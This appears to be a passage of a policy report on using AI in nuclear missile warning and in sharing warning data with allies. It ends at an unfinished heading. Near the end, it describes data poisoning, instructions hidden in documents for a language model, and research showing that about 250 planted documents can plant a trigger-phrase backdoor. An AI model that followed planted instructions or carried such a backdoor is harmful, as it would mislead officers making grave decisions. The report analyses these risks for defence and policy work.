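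Even occasional deference to the machine matters, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an officer who studies the raw data lets through 5 of every 100 serious false alarms. If the same officer accepts the machine's verdict unchecked one time in five, 20 false alarms get through that way, along with 4 of the other 80, for a total of 24. Training that halved the officer's own errors would reduce the total only to 22, so making sure the officer looked at the data every time would help much more.

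Shanahan expects automation bias to be strongest in a crisis, when officers have little time and the evidence is ambiguous. This is plausible, but Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did not reproduce a nuclear crisis, and the crews of 1979 and 1980 faced their alarms in peacetime, so neither tests his claim directly.

### Reading a summary instead of the sensors

In both American computer failures, the sensor readings were readily available. Brown wrote that during the 1980 alarms the readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. If a language-model summary replaced those boards, the officer would be judging a written account of the evidence and might not notice what it left out.

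In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the most important evidence was that working satellites and radars had detected nothing. Summaries normally report events, so a model could easily leave out these negative readings unless its designers required it to include them. It might also omit uncertainty by turning "possible launch, not confirmed by radar" into "launch detected".

On 3 June 1980, for example, a model with access only to the message traffic might have written that 200 missiles were approaching and that bomber crews had gone to their aircraft. Both statements would have accurately described the traffic, and the second would have seemed to support the first, but the crews had moved only because of the false message. One of the best clues was that the random numbers looked wrong on a screen, and they might not have looked wrong in a well-written summary.

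Language models can also invent plausible details, a fault known as hallucination. An analyst may have time to check each statement in an intelligence report against its source, but during a warning conference, an invented detail such as a second radar detection could affect the decision before anyone checked it.

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an interview study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a related problem for the president. One of the 32 experts interviewed warned that AI could instantly produce detailed, polished briefings. A president might assume that subordinates had applied a good deal of their own judgement to a briefing when they might only have passed it on. Several others feared attacks on the president's sources of information, which could lead to "good decisions based on bad information".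 These are expert opinions, and the study does not present them as a consensus.

Interviewees also worried about attacks on the people who judge the warnings. Phones, apps and data brokers reveal much about military staff, and an enemy could use AI and this information to distract or manipulate many of them at once. Existing security checks try to screen out people whose judgement or loyalty is doubtful, or who could be blackmailed. Shaw and colleagues point out that these checks treat a person's vulnerability as independent of what an enemy does. In 1979 and 1980, crews could rely on colleagues at other command posts to help catch an error. That would be harder if an enemy had misled several of them beforehand.

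Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that even advanced language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved considerably since then, so brittleness may be less of a problem now. Opacity still matters, because an officer with a few minutes cannot work out why a model stressed one report and left out another.

On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Agahi uses this conventional strike to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Faulty intelligence can lead to such a strike without AI, so the case is weak evidence about language models in particular. It is stronger evidence that having people in a targeting process does not guarantee that they check its inputs.

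Designers could reduce these risks by making every summary list each sensor and its status, including those that detected nothing, and by showing the original readings beside the text. A model could also write the cases for and against an attack being under way. But these measures make the summary longer, and officers want summaries because they are short of time.

### Who gets the saved minutes

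Supporters of AI in early warning say it could give leaders more time to think. Agahi argues that warning systems collect more data than people can process quickly in a crisis, and that software could help analysts find the relevant parts. Shaw and colleagues also list greater confidence in warnings as one of three main opportunities from new technology. A president who receives a clear assessment sooner could spend the remaining minutes questioning it.

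Critics doubt that leaders would use the extra time to deliberate. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing people's part in them, probably outweigh the benefits. He adds that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. An expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues said that leaders would have to choose from prepared options that they might not know well enough to adjust, so a few more minutes might not give them much more freedom.

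Blair estimates that about eight minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the point at which the president's advisers are on the line. After a one-minute briefing, the president has until about minute 17 to decide. Suppose AI cut the eight minutes to four. If the deadline stayed the same, the president would have 11 minutes to deliberate instead of 7. If officials kept the 7 minutes and moved the decision forward, it would come at minute 13. The ground radars, which provide the best independent check on the decision, first detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, so the president might decide before their data arrived.

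The false alarm of November 1979 supports both sides. Officers needed about a minute to find the first contradictions and several more to formally reject the warning. Software could have compared the display with the sensors in seconds, and Brzezinski would not have been called. But a faster process without that comparison might have led to a call to Carter while the attack still looked real.

Experience in conventional war suggests that armed forces often use saved time to act faster. A Pentagon official told Congress that the Maven platform had cut targeting work from weeks to hours, and he presented the speed as the benefit. Nuclear decisions are different because a president has strong reasons to wait and commanders gain nothing by finishing early. Even so, faster assessment does not remove the pressure to launch land-based missiles before an attack destroys them.

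Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They find that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office tasks. If they are right, AI will probably affect the pace of a crisis before it affects the minutes after a launch. Faster intelligence and conventional strikes could leave leaders less time to calm a confrontation before any warning arrives.

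Commanders can decide in advance how to use any time that software saves. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officers had instructions to alert the bomber force at any sign of a missile attack. After that month's false alarms, SAC told them that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. This check slowed the response a little, but it would have exposed the faulty chip. An AI system that made the comparison faster would keep that benefit only if the officers still had to wait for the result.

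## The warning data that allies receive and contribute

Allies host some of the sensors that American officers would check in those minutes, and several allied governments see the results. These arrangements are older than any plan to use AI, and they differ in how much each ally learns and what it may do with the information.

### Warning, consultation and launch

Sharing nuclear command data with allies can mean quite different things. Missile-warning data covers the time and place of a launch, the missile's path and its probable point of impact. The United States gives this data to many countries, including some with which it has no defence treaty.

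Fewer allies take part in consultation on nuclear use. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, discusses nuclear policy and would discuss a proposal to use a weapon if time allowed. South Korea and the United States launched their own forum, the Nuclear Consultative Group, in July 2023 to make the American promise to defend South Korea more credible. Its seventh meeting was due to open in Washington on 7 December 2026, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026). AsiaOne's *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026) reported that the previous meeting, in Seoul in June, dealt with deterrence and readiness. These groups discuss plans and policy, and a live warning would reach their members by other routes.

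The United States does not share launch control with anyone. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Some NATO air forces train to carry American nuclear bombs, but US troops guard them and would hand them over only on the president's order. Britain and France control their own nuclear weapons.

At NORAD, warning of an attack is separate from the decision to launch weapons. Its deputy commander is always a Canadian, who takes charge when the American commander is away. A Canadian general could therefore report high confidence that an attack was under way but have no part in deciding how the United States responded.

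Governments publish few exact timings for the warning arrangements, so the speeds in the table are approximate.

| Arrangement | What passes, and which way | How fast | What the ally may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada in NORAD | US satellite and radar warnings to a joint command centre; Canadian air-defence data in return | As the crews receive it, with an assessment in minutes | Help make the assessment and warn its own government |
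| Britain's Fylingdales radar | Missile tracks to both countries at once | Near real time | Warn its own government and forces |
| Australia | Satellite signals through an Australian relay to the US; launch reports back | Near real time | Warn its own government and forces |
| NATO and other partners | Launch reports from the US; partners' sensor data in return, where they have any | Near real time | Send people to shelter, alert missile defences, look for the launcher |
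| Japan and South Korea | Warning data among both countries and the US | Real time | Decide separately on alerts and interception |

### Canada

Canadian officers have helped to run NORAD's missile warning since the 1970s, but for most of that time Canada has stayed out of the response to a warning. In August 2004 it agreed to let NORAD pass its warnings to the US commands responsible for shooting missiles down, according to *Canada and United States Amend NORAD Agreement* (2004), from Canada's Department of National Defence. The department later explained that NORAD itself had "neither the authority nor the capability to act on the information". Canada declined to join the American missile-defence system in early 2005, so its officers could help to identify a missile heading for Toronto without any say in whether the United States tried to intercept it.

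That policy has begun to change. According to *North American Defence Cooperation* (Charron, 2026), Canada's defence minister announced in July 2025 that the country would explore air and missile defence, which removed one barrier to joining the American system.

Canada's growing contribution to the sensor network mainly helps against aircraft and cruise missiles. The military plans to put 47 stations with passive sensors, which listen without transmitting, across the North from the Alaskan border to Alert in Nunavut. Installation could start in the summer of 2027, with a first operating capability in 2029 (Duggan, 2026, *Military could begin Arctic sensor installations next summer*). Canada is also buying an Australian over-the-horizon radar, which bounces radio waves off the upper atmosphere to detect objects beyond the curve of the Earth. The deal is worth about US$1.75 billion to Australia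 (Arthur, 2026, *Canada to plug surveillance gaps with Aussie over-the-horizon radar*). Another system, North Watch, should extend coverage over the pole, though Charron does not expect it before 2032.

This investment comes as American cooperation with Canada is dwindling, according to Tucker (2026) in *Canada joins NATO innovation fund, promises ‘business as usual’ with US*. The United States would find it harder to withhold NORAD's missile warnings from Canada than most kinds of intelligence, because Canadians work in the command centre where crews assess the warnings. It would have to remove the Canadians from the watch or build a second warning process that bypassed NORAD.

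### Britain and Australia

The Royal Air Force runs the radar at Fylingdales, which lets Britain contribute warning data as well as receive it. The radar's three faces cover every direction out to roughly 5,000 kilometres, and its tracks go to British and American warning centres at the same time. Britain agreed in 2003 to an American upgrade that also let the United States use the tracks for missile defence. Britain has no interceptors that could stop an intercontinental missile, so its government uses the data chiefly for warning.

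The arrangement also gives British staff a part in the American confirmation process. When ITW/AA operators call the site to check a report, an RAF crew answers, and what the crew tells them could stop a false alarm.

Australia hosts a ground station because a satellite fixed above the Eastern Hemisphere has no line of sight to the continental United States. From the early 1970s until 1999, Australians and Americans jointly staffed a station at Nurrungar, in South Australia, that processed infrared data from the DSP satellites. A relay at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, then took over and sent the signals on to Colorado. Australia still receives launch reports, but most of the work of producing them from infrared data moved to the United States. Australian officers probably now have less chance to catch a processing error before it leads to a warning.

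### NATO and other partners

The United States calls its wider programme shared early warning. Its military doctrine describes a continuous exchange of launch information from American sensors and any sensors the partner has, sent by data link, voice or both.

Civil defence is the simplest use of shared warning data. In the 1991 Gulf War, American crews passed on warnings of Iraqi Scud missiles, which gave people in Israel a few minutes to reach shelter. Missile defence needs more detailed data to cue radars and give interceptors more time. NATO runs its missile defence from Ramstein in Germany, using a US radar at Kürecik in Turkey and interceptor sites in Romania and Poland.

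Host countries also set conditions on sharing the data. When Turkey agreed to take the Kürecik radar in 2011, its ministers insisted that the data not go to Israel. A warning network that merges data from many countries has to track where each piece came from, because the country that supplied it may have limited who can see it.

Sharing warning data can also strengthen an ally's confidence in the American guarantee, because an ally that sees the same warning as Washington has less reason to fear learning of an attack too late. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) used this argument to urge the United States to give Japan and South Korea prompt access to assessments from its infrared satellites. It added that North Korea might otherwise be tempted to probe gaps in its neighbours' warning. Carnegie did not consider shared data a complete answer to North Korea's growing variety of missiles.

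### Japan and South Korea

Allies have little time to act on warning data. For example, North Korea fired a missile over Japan at about 7.22 a.m. on 4 October 2022. The public alert sounded at 7.27, and the missile crossed northern Japan a minute or two later.

Part of the difficulty is that the Earth's curvature hides a missile from distant radars until it has climbed high enough. If we ignore mountains and the slight bending of radio waves, the lowest height at which a radar can detect a missile is the square of the distance between them divided by twice the Earth's radius. A radar 200 kilometres from the launch site can detect a missile once it is about 3 kilometres up, but one 1,000 kilometres away cannot detect it until it reaches 78 kilometres, by which time its engines may have stopped.

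South Korea's radars have the better view of a North Korean missile launch, and Japan's often have the better view of the end of a flight over the sea. In July 2019 South Korea's military reported that two North Korean missiles had flown 430 and 690 kilometres, then revised both figures to about 600. The missiles had manoeuvred below the South Korean radars' horizon.

Japan and South Korea were slow to pool their data because of disputes dating from Japan's colonial rule of Korea. Under TISA, an arrangement signed in 2014, they exchanged secrets about North Korea through the United States. South Korea's defence ministry planned to use TISA for the real-time link as well. Yang, in *The Key to Korea-US-Japan Intelligence Exchange is 'Real-Time'*, interpreted this as an attempt to avoid a domestic argument over joining an American missile-defence network. An expert quoted by NK News warned in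 June 2023 that the system had to keep working through changes in relations between Seoul and Tokyo.

US Indo-Pacific Command led the work on the link, according to Defense One's *Missile-defense platform shows warming relations between Japan, S. Korea* (2023). According to The Japan Times (2023), the three defence chiefs said in November that the link was in final testing and should help them detect and assess launches. It opened on 19 December 2023, a day after North Korea launched an intercontinental missile. The South Korean ministry said checks had "fully verified" the system and it was operating normally, according to The Korea Times (2023). It did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how many seconds the link saves or how often the three countries' tracks disagree.

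There is little information about its performance since then. When the three countries' military chiefs met in July 2026, they agreed to continue a joint exercise, and the South Korean and Japanese chiefs promised to share more intelligence. Hwang (2026), in *South Korea, US, Japan military chiefs agree to deepen security cooperation*, reported no announcement about the warning link. The foreign ministries have a separate, much slower channel. North Korea fired a barrage of short-range missiles on 20 August 2026, and diplomats from the three countries spoke by telephone the next day, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea, US, Japan share information, discuss response to NK missile launch* (2026).

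Two earlier episodes show that an ally can also misuse good data. In April 2009 a Japanese radar crew mistook a trace for a North Korean launch, and another officer wrongly added that an American satellite warning had arrived. The government announced the launch and withdrew the announcement five minutes later. When North Korea launched a rocket in April 2012, an American satellite warning reached Tokyo within a couple of minutes. Officials waited for their own radars to confirm it, but the rocket broke up before it rose into the radars' view, and the government took about 40 minutes to confirm the launch publicly.

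### Why the United States holds data back

A partner in shared early warning normally gets a processed report rather than the underlying measurements, which would reveal how dim a missile American satellites can detect and how precisely they can locate a launcher. An enemy who obtained the reports could still learn which missiles the satellites miss, for example if the reports covered every large missile but never a certain small one.

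Before a country shares warning data with an ally, an official has to decide that the ally's government may receive that kind of classified information, a step known as foreign disclosure. For missile warning, officials have to set the rules in advance because nobody could review each report while the missile was in flight. For less urgent intelligence, they have time to decide case by case, which also makes it easier to stop sharing.

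On 6 March 2026, South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, publicly named Kusong as the site of a North Korean uranium enrichment plant, which neither Seoul nor Washington had officially acknowledged. Washington regarded this as a leak of shared intelligence and told Seoul in early April that it would restrict satellite-derived intelligence on North Korea, according to *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains* (Teo, 2026). In June, at Washington's request, South Korea's spy agency did not attend a three-way meeting on North Korean cyberattacks. In October, the chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed partial restrictions but said they had not affected the country's security posture.

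The restrictions do not seem to have affected missile warning. A South Korean news report claimed in October that the United States now shared only missile-related information. Yonhap's *Spy agency denies report US only shares intelligence on NK missiles* (2026) says that the agency called the report completely untrue and said cooperation also continued on conventional forces, cybersecurity and other subjects. Under both accounts, the United States was still sharing missile information.

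South Korea's military did not announce a North Korean weapons test on 25 June until state media had reported it, and a local outlet suggested that the American restrictions had hampered tracking. A defence ministry spokesman replied that both allies had followed the projectiles in real time between 7.27 and 8.20 a.m., according to Yonhap's *S. Korea closely coordinates with US after belated disclosure* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the type of weapons tested could also explain the delay. The military announces launches when they involve ballistic missiles, and this test included rocket artillery and howitzer shells.

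The dispute was easing by early December. On 4 December, a senior South Korean official said that intelligence cooperation had not returned to normal but should soon (Ji, 2026, *Seoul expect US intelligence sharing to ‘fully normalize’*). Three days later, the president's office said the restrictions had eased significantly (Reuters, 2026, *South Korea says intelligence-sharing restrictions with US have eased, News1 reports*).

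The Nuclear Consultative Group kept to its schedule throughout these months. Washington was thus willing to discuss nuclear deterrence with Seoul while it withheld satellite intelligence on North Korea's nuclear plants, so an ally's access to one kind of information does not reliably indicate its access to another.

### Europe's own plans

European governments depend on the United States for satellite warning of missile launches. France flew two small experimental infrared satellites, called SPIRALE, from 2009 to 2011 but did not follow them with an operational system. The case for a European system became stronger in March 2025, when the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week.

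The European Union has been paying for design work through the ODIN'S EYE project, led by the German space company OHB. The project's second phase has about €90 million of EU money, enough to develop and test technology but far less than the price of a satellite network. In October 2025 France and Germany signed a letter of intent for JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout), which would combine satellites based on the ODIN'S EYE work with ground radars. The letter does not commit either government to buying anything, so Europe will rely on American satellites for some years.

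If the Europeans do build it, the United States would also benefit, because European satellites with separately developed software would provide a more independent check than a second American satellite could.

### What allies know about Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, would add many new sensors. President Trump's January 2025 order starting the programme called for a review of ways to increase cooperation with allies on missile defence, including operations, but did not commit the US to sharing data with them. In May 2025 Trump said that joining would cost Canada $61 billion, or nothing if it became the 51st state. He did not explain what information Canada would receive. Charron described the talks between the two countries as still under way in January 2026.

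The United States will find this question hard to postpone at NORAD, where Canadian and American officers serve together. If Golden Dome's satellites feed the warning system that NORAD's crews use, the United States will have to clear Canadian officers to see at least the resulting tracks. If it keeps the data in a separate American channel, the commander who assesses an attack on North America could have information that his Canadian deputy is not allowed to see.

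## Using AI to speed sharing with allies

Before an ally can read a US intelligence report, officials or their software must label it, decide whether the ally may have it, remove protected detail, convert the format, pass it through a gateway between networks, translate it and display it. Software can do most of this in seconds if officials have agreed the rules in advance. Without agreed rules, deciding whether to share the report can take longer than all the other steps together, and there is little public evidence that AI has sped up that decision.

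### Labels and disclosure decisions

Suppose a US analyst sees in a satellite picture that six mobile missile launchers have left their base, and wants to tell a nearby ally. The analyst first labels the report with its classification and the countries that may see it. Byman (2025) argues in an essay on intelligence sharing that the US system favours security over sharing. Analysts therefore often default to NOFORN, meaning "not releasable to foreign nationals", even when a report reveals no highly sensitive source. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* calls overly restrictive classification a significant obstacle to sharing command data. The officials GAO interviewed knew of no one working on a solution.

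A language model could compare the launcher report with the official classification guides and suggest a label. Experiments with similar tools have had promising results, but they used few documents, and the human labels the tools learned from were themselves uncertain. A tool trained on old labels would also learn to mark too much as NOFORN. A tool that followed the guides exactly would still block sharing when the guides were out of date. In GAO's *Space Operations*, a July 2025 review of military cooperation with allies, Space Force officials said they could not carry out an order to share information on certain capabilities because the guides were out of date.

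Rules for such tools are still developing. ISOO (2026), the US office that sets standards for classification markings, has issued guidance on using AI with classified information. But the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (DoD OIG, 2025) found a more basic gap, which was that the department had no standard for labelling data on the networks it shares with partners. Software on those networks therefore could not rely on a label meaning the same thing everywhere.

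Next, a foreign disclosure officer checks whether a policy or past decision allows the ally to have this kind of information. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes the process for arms sales and the classified information that goes with them. Those cases move more slowly than live intelligence, but they show which steps take time. One official estimated that over 70 per cent of the cases continue something the United States already shares, which an officer can approve under existing authority. Finding out whether a precedent exists usually goes smoothly but can take up to a year. The committee that considers exceptions to national disclosure policy has ten days for each review.

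After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, officials completed some reviews in weeks instead of the usual year, and others within hours. They did this by working overtime and putting other cases aside. No agency appears to have published a comparable time saving from an AI disclosure tool.

AI could most plausibly speed up the search for precedents. AFCEA's *Groundbreaking Disclosure of Information Has Made the Difference* quotes Daniel Simpson, a retired US Air Force general, calling disclosure "ripe for automation" because it involves so many rules. But each military department keeps its own database, and officers cannot always see the other departments' databases. Some officials told GAO that putting the records in one system could create a security risk.

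The Pentagon has also been working on AI to declassify old records, and an official on that project told Federal News Network that the same principles apply to foreign disclosure. A briefing on automated declassification published by the National Archives (2024) is more cautious, saying that some kinds of exempt information will always need human review and that algorithms should help by giving the reviewer context.

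GAO found that intelligence agencies sometimes require further approval before US Space Command can send allies information already marked as releasable to them, which can delay sharing. In one case, officials avoided such delays by obtaining blanket approval to share certain types of information with a few allies.

### Removing detail and crossing networks

The analyst then has to remove anything that would expose how the United States got the information, such as the sharpness of the picture or the time the satellite passed overhead. Several US agencies have tested software that suggests what to black out in records requested under freedom of information law, and a person makes the final choice. A language model could also rewrite the launcher report without the protected details.

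Some details are sensitive only in combination. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, gives the example of a satellite picture of a field. The picture may be unclassified by itself but become highly classified once someone attaches the date, the place and the satellite's orbit. A tool that checked each sentence separately would miss such combinations, and one that checked each report separately could miss them too if the ally already had the other pieces.

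GAO found that differences in data and systems often make it impractical for the United States to use space information that allies are ready to provide. Ordinary software can convert a report into an ally's format once engineers have written a converter. A language model can help them write the converter, which they can then test. This is safer for regular traffic than having the model reinterpret every message.

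The report next reaches a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway that passes approved data between networks of different classification or ownership. The gateway can check numbers easily, because software can reject a latitude above 90 degrees or a field that should not be there. Releasing free text is harder to automate because it can reveal a secret in ordinary words. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes a new gateway that replaces manual transfers between unclassified and classified systems, such as burning CDs. It speeds up traffic within the US military but does not release anything to allies.

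Machine translation takes seconds, but a small error can mislead an ally. If it translates "the launchers may have left" as "the launchers have left", the ally's duty officer will see a possible movement reported as confirmed.

### Why launch reports already move quickly

A launch report needs little of this work because it contains the same few items every time. Officials set its disclosure rules in advance, and the format can leave out anything they have not cleared. In the table, only the disclosure range is based on published figures, which come from arms sales. The other times are rough estimates.

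| Step | Launch report under an agreed rule | New kind of intelligence report |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Software adds a fixed label in under a second | An analyst chooses one in minutes |
| Disclosure decision | Officials made it in advance | Hours to months |
| Protected detail | The format leaves it out | An analyst rewrites the text in minutes to hours |
| Format | Under a second | Minutes by hand, or weeks if engineers need a new converter |
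| Gateway | An automatic check in seconds | A person reads the text in minutes or longer |
| Translation | Numbers and codes need none | Seconds, or longer if a linguist checks it |
| Display | Seconds | Seconds, if the ally's system can open the file |

Newer AI could save very little time in the middle column and more in the right-hand column, but the larger saving is possible only if officials also change the rules. Suppose a new kind of report waits 48 hours for a disclosure decision and needs two hours of other work. If AI cut that work to ten minutes, the total time would fall by less than 4 per cent. If a standing rule had already settled disclosure, the same tools would cut the total by 92 per cent, from two hours to ten minutes.

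AI is therefore more likely to help with sharing intelligence, background information and plans. When an ally receives a launch report, its officers may want to know whether the launching country had announced a test, whether its forces were on exercise and what the United States had seen in the days before. This information comes in many formats, often as free text. Receiving it sooner could help an ally recognise a false alarm.

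Plans need to be shared even earlier. Defense One's *Allies struggle to work with US military in space operations, GAO finds* (2025) reported that many countries missed a US space exercise they had attended in previous years because the plan behind it could not be released to foreigners. A tool that produced a releasable version could have helped, if an official had time to approve it. By July 2026 the Pentagon had not carried out any of GAO's three public recommendations on working with allies in space, according to FDD's *Space Force Is Deepening Allied Cooperation. Congress Should Track the Results* (2026).

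Using data that was never secret also saves time. The Space Force's Joint Commercial Operations cell gives partners commercial sensor data about objects in space without a disclosure review. It had trained operators from 18 countries by the time of GAO's review. But the cell worked only five days a week, and Space Force officials said the US military could not use its data for operations because it might not meet military standards. NATO (2026) and the US Space Force launched a marketplace for commercial space data in November, which should make such data easier for allies to buy.

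### Shared platforms

A shared platform can reduce how often staff have to convert and move a report. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, six months after first setting out its requirements, according to DefenseScoop. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and a NATO board approved it for the alliance's classified network (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). It can run models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta.

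Colonel Arnel David, who directs the programme, said his team had connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) also quotes him on Maven's controls, which limit what each user may see according to identity and need to know. All 32 NATO members have access. David told Forces News in *Melting the frozen middle* that some middle-ranking officers would still rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

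These accounts show that NATO installed Maven quickly, but they do not measure how much sooner reports reach allies or how often those reports are wrong. Maven handles information only after a country has decided to give it to NATO, and it cannot make an American NOFORN report releasable.

Sharing data with allies still takes a lot of human work, as the US military's partner networks show. During the Balikatan exercise in the Philippines in April and May 2026, forces from eight nations could see a common map of the operation for the first time. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Balikatan 2026 Debuts Groundbreaking Common Operating Picture* (2026) says the technical work took more than eight years. Disclosure officers and other specialists made sure data carried the right tags to pass the gateways, and staff could tailor the map to each country's security requirements. The command's account does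 not mention AI. The exercise was also the first operational use of the command's new partner network as the force's main command network, according to Naval News' *New INDOPACOM Mission Network links allies during Balikatan* (2026).

The Air Force is developing a Pentagon-wide equivalent called SABRE, for information classified up to secret. In July 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the Pentagon had not clearly defined what SABRE must do before its release. Meanwhile, the department was sharing secrets through many separate networks, and the technology was "outpacing the policy".

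Partners also want assurance that the United States will not pass their data to countries they do not trust, an official said in GovCIO Media's *Indo-Pacific Leaders Say Coalition Comms ‘Not a Technical Problem’*. Another official told Defense One (2025) that a current partner "may not be our ally in six months". A platform can cut off such a partner's access, but the partner will still have the information it has already read.

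All of this evidence comes from conventional operations, exercises, arms sales or general space cooperation. GAO counts missile warning as one of the military's space missions but does not link its public examples of delay to that mission. There is no public evidence that AI has released nuclear-warning data to an ally, and Cotton gave no example when he linked AI to coordination with allies.

### How faster sharing can mislead

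The most obvious failure is releasing something that should have stayed secret. If a tool handled 10,000 reports a day and wrongly released one in 10,000, the United States would expose about one secret a day. Human officers make mistakes too, but they handle fewer reports.

Removing too much can be just as harmful. Suppose the original report says that six launchers left the base and that cloud hid its northern half. A tool set to filter cautiously deletes the mention of cloud because it reveals when the satellite passed. The ally may then assume that the other launchers stayed. The remaining text is accurate, but it misleads the ally, who does not know that anything was removed.

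Redaction can also remove the report's source and the analyst's doubts. This is especially dangerous between allies, because a report can return to the country that wrote it and look like confirmation. For example, an ally's language model might combine the American report with local news in a new summary. The ally sends the summary to Washington, where another model translates it. The American analyst now has a second report of six missing launchers, which appears to come from an independent foreign service.

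Officials could make this mistake before AI existed, but an analyst might have recognised the familiar wording. Language models change the wording each time they summarise or translate a report. They also cut the time a report takes to come back from days to minutes, so it may arrive while officers are still deciding what to do. In the earlier example of double counting, one repeated report raised an estimate from 50 to 90 per cent.

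The United States often shares information through separate agreements with each country, an arrangement Pentagon officials compared to a hub and spokes when speaking to GAO. Two allies could each receive a version of the same American report without knowing that the other had one. If they compared notes, each might mistake their agreement for independent support.

Data poisoning is a deliberate version of the problem. Simpson worried that sharing with a partner whose systems were insecure might mean "handing it off to an adversary". An intruder in those systems could also send false information back. The intruder might invent a radar track, alter reports later used to train an American model, or hide instructions in a document for a language model to follow.

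Even a small share of false material in a model's training data can be enough to corrupt it. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden fault. The number was roughly the same for every model size they tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The fault made the models produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase, which users would quickly notice. A subtle bias in military reporting might be harder to plant, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a minor partner contributes too little data to matter.

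### Remedies and their costs

The permanent source records that would help fusion software avoid double counting would also expose circular reports. But governments may refuse to attach these records to the reports they share, because the records could reveal a satellite or an informant. Using a random serial number instead avoids some of the risk. The number doesn't identify the source to the ally, but if the ally sends back a summary with the number attached, American software can recognise the original report. This works only if every ally's tools preserve the numbers when they merge reports, and even a random number may reveal that two reports share a source.

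Digital signatures can show who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. Allies have to issue, protect and replace the secret keys that create the signatures, and cancel them when a partner leaves. A signature does not show that the contents are true, because a partner's radar computer may sign a false track if an intruder controls it.

Confidence labels would stop allies from treating a report of a "possible" movement as confirmed, though they would first have to agree on what the labels mean. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, while British analysts use it for 55 to 75 per cent. Translation into Korean or Polish could widen the gap. Numbers would be clearer but might suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

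A person should approve the release of each new category of information. Software could then handle later reports of the same type and send anything unusual to a disclosure officer. These officers are scarce. The Navy alone estimated that it lacked 126 full-time staff for release and disclosure work, and GAO heard that some officers rotate to another job just as they become proficient. If one officer must approve hundreds of suggestions a day, they may end up approving them without a real review.

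The most expensive safeguard is for each ally to make its own assessment before it sees another's conclusion. That requires analysts, software and preferably some independent sensors, which small countries may not be able to afford. It also takes time, so it suits intelligence gathered over several days better than warning of a missile already in flight. Even then, an ally could record what its own radar had detected before opening the American assessment.

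### When allies' systems disagree

Allies are likely to use different AI systems for at least some of this work. France planned to test its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise in June 2026, and its army has built a language model called Berthier for staff officers (Ruitenberg, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, 2026). The Dutch parliament has called for an alternative to Palantir, which makes Maven, within two years. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, argues that European allies need to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. It also says that US and European policies are diverging, with Washington putting speed first and European governments giving more weight to safety and accountability.

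Using different systems could let the allies check one another more independently, but the systems may also reach different conclusions in a crisis. An American system might classify the launchers' departure as an exercise while the ally's system flags it as preparation for an attack.

Sometimes the systems would only appear to disagree. Both might put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent, but if the American system's threshold for an alert were 50 per cent and the ally's were 30, only the ally's would raise one. Officers who saw only the alerts would think the evidence conflicted, when the two governments had chosen different levels of caution. Showing the estimate beside the alert would prevent this misunderstanding.

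A real disagreement is harder to settle because the American system may have evidence that the ally's system lacks, and officials may not be allowed to disclose it. GAO found that senior allied officers on exchange in US space operations sometimes had to delegate tasks to junior Americans because the allied officers could not see the relevant information. In a crisis, the same restrictions could leave an ally unable to check an American assurance.

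The ally might then act on its own system's warning by dispersing aircraft or raising the alert level of its missiles. The other side could detect those movements and respond, giving both the American and allied systems real military activity to report. The two systems would then agree, which would seem to confirm the first warning even if it was wrong.

To reduce this risk, officers need to compare evidence before they compare conclusions. They could start with which sensors observed the base, when, and what they could not detect. In peacetime, officials could clear these details for release, as they already do for launch reports, so that nobody has to seek a disclosure decision during the call. Averaging the two systems' answers would be a poor substitute, because if one model relied on a false report, the error would carry into the average.

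## Showing that an AI warning system is safe enough

Before a warning crew relies on new software, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. Engineers call the evidence and argument behind that decision assurance. For ordinary software, much of the evidence comes from running the program many times in realistic conditions and counting the failures. Such testing works badly for missile warning because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to test against, and serious false alarms must be so rare that a test will almost never include one. An enemy can also change its missiles or tactics after the tests are over.

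### How long a clean test must last

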